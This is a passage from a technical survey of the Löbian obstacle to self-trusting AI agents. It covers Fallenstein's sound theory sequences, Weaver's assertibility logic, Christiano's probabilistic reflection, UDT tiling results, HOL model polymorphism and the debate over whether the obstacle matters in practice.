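Fallenstein and Paul Christiano found another way to avoid the theorem, which is to let each theory trust the next only about some statements. The series that Fallenstein (2013), in *An infinitely descending sequence of sound theories each proving the next consistent*, describes uses Herreshoff's condition with ZFC (ZF plus the axiom of choice). To keep the two series apart, call the new theories S₀, S₁, S₂ and so on. S_n is PA plus a single axiom:

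n does not encode a proof of a contradiction in ZFC → S_{n+1} is consistent

If ZFC is consistent, every S_n is consistent, by nearly the same proof as for Herreshoff's theories. For the S_n, consistency is enough for truth, because the only axiom S_n adds to PA is that S_{n+1} is consistent if a certain condition holds. Since S_{n+1} is consistent, that axiom is true.

Because S_n proves that S_{n+1} is consistent, it also proves that any Π₁ statement provable in S_{n+1} is true. This limited kind of trust covers statements of the form "for all l, ψ(k, l)", where a computer can decide whether ψ holds of any two given numbers. If such a statement is false for some k, there is a counterexample l, and PA can verify the counterexample by calculation. S_{n+1} contains PA, so it would refute the statement. If S_{n+1} also proved the statement, it would be inconsistent.

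This is enough for a goal such as not destroying the world, provided that a computer could in principle determine whether the world still exists at tick l. Such an agent can require safety at all ticks, with no κ. The trust does not extend to the claim that ZFC is inconsistent, which says that a number with a certain property exists. This is why the series does not prove the falsehood that Herreshoff's theories prove.

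The theories get weaker along the series, since S_n proves that S_{n+1} is consistent and S_{n+1} cannot prove this itself. Fallenstein argued that, from some point on, the theories nevertheless all have the same proof-theoretic ordinal, a common measure of a theory's strength. This is because the ordinals can never rise along the series, and an infinite sequence of ordinals cannot keep falling. Fallenstein conjectured that they equal PA's ordinal from the start, but had not had time to check.

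S₀ proves everything S₁ does and more, but there is still a reason to use S₁: an agent using S₀ can approve a successor that uses S₁ but not, by this method, one that uses S₀. The existence of a stronger theory is not enough reason to reject S₁. S₀ plus the statement that S₀ is consistent is stronger than S₀, so the same reasoning would rule out S₀ as well.

Logicians already knew that series of this kind exist. The positive half of the theorem of Friedman, Smoryński and Solovay is that a program can generate an infinite series of sound theories, each of which proves the next one consistent. Łełyk and Walsh remark that such series generally depend on self-reference or other ad hoc tricks, and that it may be impossible to build one from natural theories. The reference to ZFC in the axiom of S_n is a trick of this sort, though Fallenstein notes that one can replace ZFC with S₀.

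There is also a limit to how far the trust can be widened. A theory is 2-consistent if all its theorems of the form "there is an x such that for all y, ψ(x, y)" are true, with ψ again decidable. The sentence that causes trouble in the procrastination paradox has this form, since it means that there is a tick for which no number encodes a certain proof. Fedor Pakhomov and Walsh proved that no program can generate an infinite list of 2-consistent theories that each prove the next one 2-consistent. They also showed that such lists exist for 1-consistency, which covers only theorems of the form "there is an x such that ψ(x)".

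### From avoiding disaster to discounted utility

Fallenstein and Soares used the sound series for agents that do more than avoid disaster. Their agent has a default action and takes another only if it can prove that the other is at least as good. To score an action, the agent multiplies the expected utility at each future tick t, a number between 0 and 1, by a discount factor γ_t and adds up the results. The discount factors have a finite sum, so the far future counts for less and less.

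A comparison of two infinite sums does not look like a Π₁ statement, but they showed how to rewrite it as one. For any two cut-off ticks M and N, the following must hold:

(discounted utility of the new action up to M) + (sum of all γ_t after M) ≥ (discounted utility of the default up to N)

The left side assumes that everything goes as well as possible after M, and the right side gives the default no credit for anything after N. If the new action is worse, the comparison fails once M and N are large enough. If all the quantities are rational and computable, a computer can check each instance, so the whole comparison is a Π₁ statement, and an agent that uses S_n can rely on a successor's proof of it in S_{n+1}. Fallenstein and Soares still called this a partial solution.

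Discounting works here because any shortfall shows up after finitely many ticks. Squark similarly pointed out that the paradox disappears for any goal where every failure becomes irreversible at some finite time. "Press the button eventually" does not meet this condition, because a later press can always achieve it.

### Letting κ stand for an infinite ordinal

In Squark's own variant of T_κ, the agent can ask an oracle whether κ is greater than a given number, instead of using κ as a time limit. The agent treats the oracle as a black box, and the oracle always answers yes. The agent still believes that κ is finite, so it expects that some distant descendant will find κ too small and fail to build a successor of the same strength.

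To remove this false expectation, *Tiling agents with transfinite parametric polymorphism* lets κ pick out an ordinal, which may be infinite. The agent was then supposed to prove that the chain never ends by verifying that the ordinal is at least ω, the first infinite ordinal. Soares doubted this because every descending chain of ordinals is finite. Squark replied that the construction shifts the oracle's answers at each step instead of lowering the ordinal.

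The proof failed for another reason, which Squark later explained in a notice at the top of the post. The soundness schema replaces κ with κ−1, so the ordinal version needs an ordinal immediately below the one κ denotes. Some ordinals, such as ω, have no immediate predecessor, since every finite number is followed by another finite number. Squark withdrew the result but not the earlier version with finite κ, and left the post up for its discussion.

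According to Soares, Fallenstein had by then found a different way to use ordinals, the original "Fallenstein's monster". It can express goals such as doing something eventually, where the agent has a while before it must choose a deadline. Soares added that some goals are still hard to express, and connected this to the procrastination paradox.

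## Rival answers and later work on tiling

### Acting on what is assertible

In Fallenstein's approach, the parent draws a weaker conclusion from a successor's proof. Weaver instead lets an agent act on a wider range of conclusions. In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness*, an agent may perform an action once it has proved a certain sentence φ. Its assistant, which uses the same theory, reports a proof of φ. The agent cannot infer φ from the report, so it has to check the proof line by line, even though it knows the check will succeed.

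The obvious repair is to let the agent act on "φ is provable" as well as on φ. This works for the assistant, but not for an agent that has proved "either φ is true or φ is provable" without knowing which. It also fails in cases like the hydra game, where the agent knows it can prove every instance of a general claim but cannot prove the claim itself.

Yudkowsky and Herreshoff had asked whether there is a theory that, whenever it proves that it can prove every instance of a general claim, also proves the claim itself. Weaver showed that no consistent theory an AI could use does this if it contains PA. Such a theory proves that, for every number g, it can prove "g does not encode a proof of 0 = 1 in this theory". If g encodes no such proof, a calculation confirms it, and if g does encode one, the theory is inconsistent and proves everything. If the theory also proved the general claim that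 no number encodes such a proof, it would prove its own consistency, which no consistent theory of this kind can do.

Weaver therefore adds a predicate for "assertible", which means that a sentence has a perfect rational justification. We write Wφ for "φ is assertible". The main rules are:

- Capture: φ → Wφ.
- W distributes over "and", "if" and "for all". For example, W(φ → ψ) gives Wφ → Wψ.
- A further axiom makes all the other axioms assertible.
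- The converse of capture, Wφ → φ, is not an axiom.
- The logic is intuitionistic, so the theory does not assume that a sentence containing W is either true or false.

The enlarged theory proves that all its theorems are assertible, because its axioms are assertible and its rules preserve assertibility. Löb's theorem does not apply, since the theory proves "if φ is provable, then Wφ" but cannot in general get from Wφ to φ.

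Self-reference is also harmless here. Let L mean "L is not assertible". Assuming L gives ¬WL by definition and WL by capture, so the theory proves ¬L, but no contradiction follows. Adding Wφ → φ as an axiom would make the theory inconsistent, and adding the law of excluded middle for W would let it prove that 0 = 1 is assertible.

Agents then follow the extra rule that if φ permits an action, so does Wφ. In the hydra game, the agent proves that every instance of the general claim is provable, so every instance is assertible, and so is the general claim. The agent can then act on the claim without being able to prove it. Its designers have reason to accept this because Weaver proved that if the base theory is true, the enlarged theory never proves that a false arithmetical sentence is assertible, however many Ws precede it. Consistency of the base theory is not enough. PA plus the axiom "PA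 is inconsistent" is consistent, but the enlarged version proves that 0 = 1 is assertible.

### Weaver's agents also need unknown numbers

The rule covers an assistant that only proves theorems. A successor that acts is harder to trust, because the parent must vouch in advance for every judgment the successor might make. Weaver's solution uses constants κ₁, κ₂, κ₃, …, with the axiom κ_i = κ_(i+1) + 1 for each i. Agent i acts only after proving that the action leads to W^κ_i G, which is the goal G with κ_i Ws in front of it. Suppose agent 1 is considering whether to activate agent 2.

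1. If agent 1 activates agent 2, agent 2 will perform some action b. Weaver assumes that agent 1 can prove this.
2. Agent 2 will then have a proof of b → W^κ₂ G.
3. Whatever is provable is assertible, so W(b → W^κ₂ G).
4. Agent 2 performs b, so Wb by capture. Because W distributes over "if", W(W^κ₂ G) follows.
5. There are now κ₂ + 1 Ws, and κ₂ + 1 is κ₁. Activating agent 2 therefore leads to W^κ₁ G, as agent 1's rule requires.

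Trusting a proof adds one W here, much as it uses up one tick in T_κ. Weaver's argument has no clock to offset this, so each agent needs its own constant. The argument also requires a proof that the successor will act, whereas Yudkowsky and Herreshoff count inaction as harmless. However, G does not have to be a goal that can fail at a definite time.

Since the list never ends, κ₁ must be larger than every ordinary number. Unlike T_κ, Weaver's axioms therefore have only nonstandard models. The problem is limited, because any one proof uses only finitely many of the constants, and ordinary numbers can satisfy the axioms for those.

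Weaver called the two constructions in the 2013 report clever but said they have "a nonstandard flavor", which is probably unavoidable unless the problem changes. "Nonstandard" describes Herreshoff's theories and Weaver's own constants literally, but T_κ only loosely.

### Dropping one of Löb's conditions

In *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, Seth Ahrenbach keeps self-reference, necessitation and axiom K but drops axiom 4, which for beliefs means that an agent that believes φ also believes that it believes φ. He replaces it with the weaker condition that an agent believes φ only if it does not believe that it fails to know φ.

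Agents that act on proofs do not have this option. For them axiom 4 is a theorem, because PA can verify any actual proof by calculation.

Ahrenbach's logic has a further problem, the knower paradox, because it keeps the axiom that whatever an agent knows is true. Let M mean "the agent does not know M". If the agent knew M, M would be true, so the agent would not know it. Therefore the agent does not know M. But that is what M says, so the logic has proved M, and by necessitation the agent knows M, which is a contradiction. The proof does not use axiom 4. The paradox does not affect the logic's belief operator, because the logic does not require beliefs to be true.

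### Replacing proof with probability

*Reflection in Probabilistic Logic*, a Less Wrong post of March 2013, announced an idea that Paul Christiano had developed with Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihaly Barasz. A theory cannot define truth for its own sentences, but it can contain a symbol P for the probabilities that it assigns to them. Christiano's principle is:

a < P(φ) < b → P(a < P(⌈φ⌉) < b) = 1

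If the probability of φ lies strictly between a and b, Christiano's logic assigns probability 1 to the statement that it does. The post's example is the sentence "You assign this statement a probability less than 30%", which is true if you assign it 29 percent and false if you assign it 30 percent. The logic gives this sentence a probability of 30 percent. It also assigns probability 1 to the statement that this value is extremely close to 30 percent, but does not settle which side of 30 percent it is on.

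This imprecision blocks Löb's theorem. If we read □φ as "φ has probability 1", axiom 4 requires certainty that the probability is exactly 1, but the principle gives certainty only that it is above 0.999, above 0.9999 and so on.

The proof that such probabilities exist uses a fixed-point theorem and gives no way to compute them. The post warned that the Löbian obstacle would remain until someone produced a computable version and a worked example of an agent using it to modify itself.

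Fallenstein later found that Christiano's logic runs into the procrastination paradox. Suppose the agent at tick t presses the button exactly when it assigns a probability below 0.9 to a later press.

1. Suppose the agent at tick t does press. Then the probability of a press after t is below 0.9.
2. The probability of a press after t+1 is no higher, so it is also below 0.9.
3. By Christiano's principle, the logic is certain of line 2, and hence certain that the agent at t+1 presses.
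4. The probability of a press after t is therefore 1, which contradicts line 1.

So no agent ever presses, although each thinks a later press is at least 90 percent likely. *Reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* describes a similar failure for reflective oracles, which are derived from Christiano's logic. The oracle must assign probability 1 to an eventual press, but this does not force any particular agent to press.

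A commenter on the 2013 post raised a different problem for agents that maximise expected utility. Let G be the statement "G has a probability below 10 percent", which then gets a probability of 10 percent. Option A pays 10 if G is false and nothing if G is true, while option B always pays 5. Option A is worth about 9, so it looks better. But an agent that is certain to choose B gives choosing A a probability of zero, and Christiano's principle does not restrict its beliefs conditional on choosing A. The agent can therefore believe that G would probably be true if it chose A, and settle for 5.

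### Tiling for agents that maximise expected utility

Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning, but he did not show that any probabilistic agent tiles. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport sketch several tiling results for such agents in *Understanding Trust* (2025). They say that a set of properties tiles if an agent that has them has no motive to change them.

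Their agents use updateless decision theory (UDT), which Wei Dai introduced in 2009. A UDT agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned anything about its situation. In the standard example, a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. On heads, the predictor asks the agent for $10. On tails, it pays the agent $100 only if the agent would have paid on heads. An agent that decides based on having seen heads refuses to pay, so before the toss it would have wanted to change itself into an agent that pays. A UDT agent pays on heads, so it has no reason to change itself.

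Demski and colleagues define a policy as a list of the agent's action for each observation. A self-modifying action fixes some of these responses in advance. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that the agent's utility depends only on its outward behaviour. They need this assumption because tiling would be impossible if agents lost utility for staying the same.

Their first theorem is about UDT 1.1, the version that chooses a whole policy at once. For every policy that uses self-modification, another policy without it leads to the same behaviour and, by fairness, is equally good. So the agent never strictly prefers to modify itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because a single calculation settles everything, and the agent never has to trust a decision it cannot foresee.

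UDT 1.0 chooses each response separately, which can lead to poor coordination. Suppose an agent must twice choose between a red and a green button, without remembering its first choice. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it expects its other choice to be red, it presses red. Such an agent would have a reason to turn itself into a UDT 1.1 agent, so any tiling theorem for UDT 1.0 has to rule out such cases by assumption. One theorem assumes that every action in a good policy also looks good on its own. Demski and colleagues object that the agent then trusts itself only because the theorem assumes its decisions are good.

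In their main theorem, the agent reasons about its own decision procedure. Suppose that on observation o the agent could take a self-modifying action m that would force it to do a on another observation o′.

1. By fairness, m is exactly as good as pretending to perform m on o and then doing a on o′ anyway.
2. This is at most as good as the best pair of responses to o and o′, where the response to o is not a self-modification.
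3. Suppose the agent knows only that its response to o′ will be the one from the best pair, without knowing which action that is. The theorem assumes that the agent can still expect at least the value of the best pair.
4. The theorem also assumes that this response is the one UDT 1.0 would choose on o′ by itself.
5. The agent knows that it follows UDT 1.0, so it already expects to respond in this way. Some ordinary action on o is therefore at least as good as m.

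In step 3, the agent relies on the result of a calculation it has not carried out. Fallenstein's parent also relies on a proof it has not seen, but a true axiom of T_κ permits this. Step 3 relies on a strong assumption instead. Demski and colleagues compare this assumption to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you know what the move is, and call it almost a violation of the Vingean principle.

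They also restrict m, which can change only one response and cannot force another self-modification. This excludes a successor that builds its own successor, which is the case T_κ was designed for. A modification in this framework also can't make the agent reason faster, which T_κ allows.

Two further gaps concern computation. The agent must estimate its own future estimates, and this requires something like Christiano's logic, which is uncomputable. A real agent is also uncertain about calculations it has not finished. Demski and colleagues propose handling this with logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before they are proved or disproved. But a logical inductor's early beliefs can be almost arbitrary, and UDT relies on early beliefs. The inductor's full belief state is also too large for it to assign a probability to a sentence describing that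 state. Sam Eisenstat has proposed a modification that deals with the size problem. Demski and colleagues conjecture that further coherence conditions would let a version of UDT 1.0 tile.

### Model polymorphism in a theorem prover

The closest descendant of Fallenstein's idea is the software in Fallenstein and Kumar's *Proof-producing reflection for HOL* (2015), which works with HOL4, a program that checks proofs in higher-order logic (HOL). Ramana Kumar and others had already described HOL inside HOL and proved there that every provable statement is true in every model. Fallenstein and Kumar built a model in which statements of the inner HOL mean the same as their counterparts in the outer HOL. If a statement is provable in the inner HOL, it is true in this model, so its counterpart is true in the outer HOL.

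Gödel's theorem implies that the outer HOL needs an extra assumption. Fallenstein and Kumar assume that a strongly inaccessible cardinal exists. Such a cardinal is an infinite size so large that ordinary set theory cannot prove it exists. Each further layer of trust needs another such cardinal, larger than the last.

Their method for using this repeatedly is called model polymorphism. Their example is an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but may replace itself with a new version. It accepts version v only with a proof that, for every t, if there are t nested cardinals, v and its successors stay safe for t updates. The initial system, v₀, then satisfies its own requirement:

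1. An ordinary check shows that v₀ is safe before any update.
2. Suppose there are t+1 nested cardinals and v₀ accepts v. By the reflection principle, the proof that came with v can be trusted for t cardinals, so v is safe for t updates.
3. The replacement of v₀ by v counts as one update, so v₀ is safe for t+1 updates.

The number t has the same role as κ. Trusting a proof uses up one cardinal and leaves one fewer update to cover. The assumptions are much stronger than those for T_κ. To conclude that v₀ is safe through any number of updates, the designers must assume that, for every t, there are t nested cardinals. Fallenstein and Kumar note that a Mahlo cardinal, which is larger still, would guarantee this.

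They wrote about 1,800 lines of code that produce these reflection theorems automatically, supported by about 1,000 lines of proof script. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), the work ran into difficulties the theory had not predicted, mostly because a single HOL definition can apply to many types. They next planned to build toy agents that use model polymorphism.

An external reviewer for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, in *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI’s Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), considered Fallenstein and Kumar's work the first demonstration of arbitrarily deep reflective reasoning in a general-purpose mechanised logic. The reviewer also pointed out that the operating system was only an example. Fallenstein and Kumar had not verified any self-updating program, and had apparently not written a proof checker that could run inside HOL, which such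 a program would need.

### Whether the obstacle matters in practice

Some critics doubt that anyone needs a solution. In a Less Wrong discussion in November 2013, Jacob Steinhardt, then a graduate student, suggested requiring a safety proof for every proposed change to an AI's method of choosing actions. The AI would miss some changes that are safe but not provably safe, but Steinhardt did not consider this a serious loss. It could also restrict itself to changes that are easy to analyse, as programmers who verify software already do.

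Fallenstein replied that MIRI's work starts from the requirement of a proof for each change. Steinhardt believed that the first AI would be safe because it would accept only changes with a safety proof, and a change with a safety proof is safe. The AI needs to make the same inference about its successor, but Löb's theorem blocks it. Analysing each program in detail does not remove this need, because the first AI cannot analyse its millionth successor, designed by an AI far more intelligent than the first.

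This answers the proposal, but it does not show that real AI systems will rely on proofs. Steinhardt mainly objected that MIRI had no concrete example of a system that ran into the obstacle, and that human reasoning seems to manage without formal self-trust. Fallenstein agreed about human reasoning but doubted that such reasoning could make an AI confident enough to survive billions of changes to itself. Fallenstein could offer only toy models as examples, because nobody knew how to write down a general AI of any kind.

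Two reviewers inside Open Philanthropy sided mostly with Steinhardt. One thought the problem probably disappears for probabilistic reasoners that judge their own reliability by the kind of evidence people use, but did not consider the matter settled. The other expected AI systems to reason by heuristics and use logic only where it helps. Today's leading systems, which are trained neural networks, fit that expectation. The second reviewer also suggested two easier workarounds for an AI that does rely on proofs. Designers could add enough layers of soundness for any finite number of successors, or let the AI replace individual components as long as each keeps certain simple properties. These measures would suffice for many practical purposes, but they do not provide an unlimited chain of successors that the parent cannot predict.

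*Escaping the Löbian Obstacle*, a later Less Wrong post, argues that the obstacle disappears once we distinguish an agent's logic from its beliefs about that logic. No agent can prove that its own reasoning is sound, but every agent that acts on its reasoning assumes it is. If the agent holds this belief outside the formal system, it can extend the belief to any proof in the same logic, whoever finds the proof. The agent should not be certain of the belief and should revise it if its reasoning fails.

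The best reply in the comments is that adding the belief to the logic gives a new, stronger logic. An agent using the stronger logic can trust proofs in the original logic but not proofs in the stronger one, so it can't trust a successor that has the same belief. The post's author answered that the parent only needs to trust the successor's proofs in the original logic. But the parent's argument that the successor is safe uses the additional belief. If agents may act on such arguments, the successor may too, and the parent has no reason to trust it when it does. If they may not, the parent can't act on its own argument and so can't build the successor.
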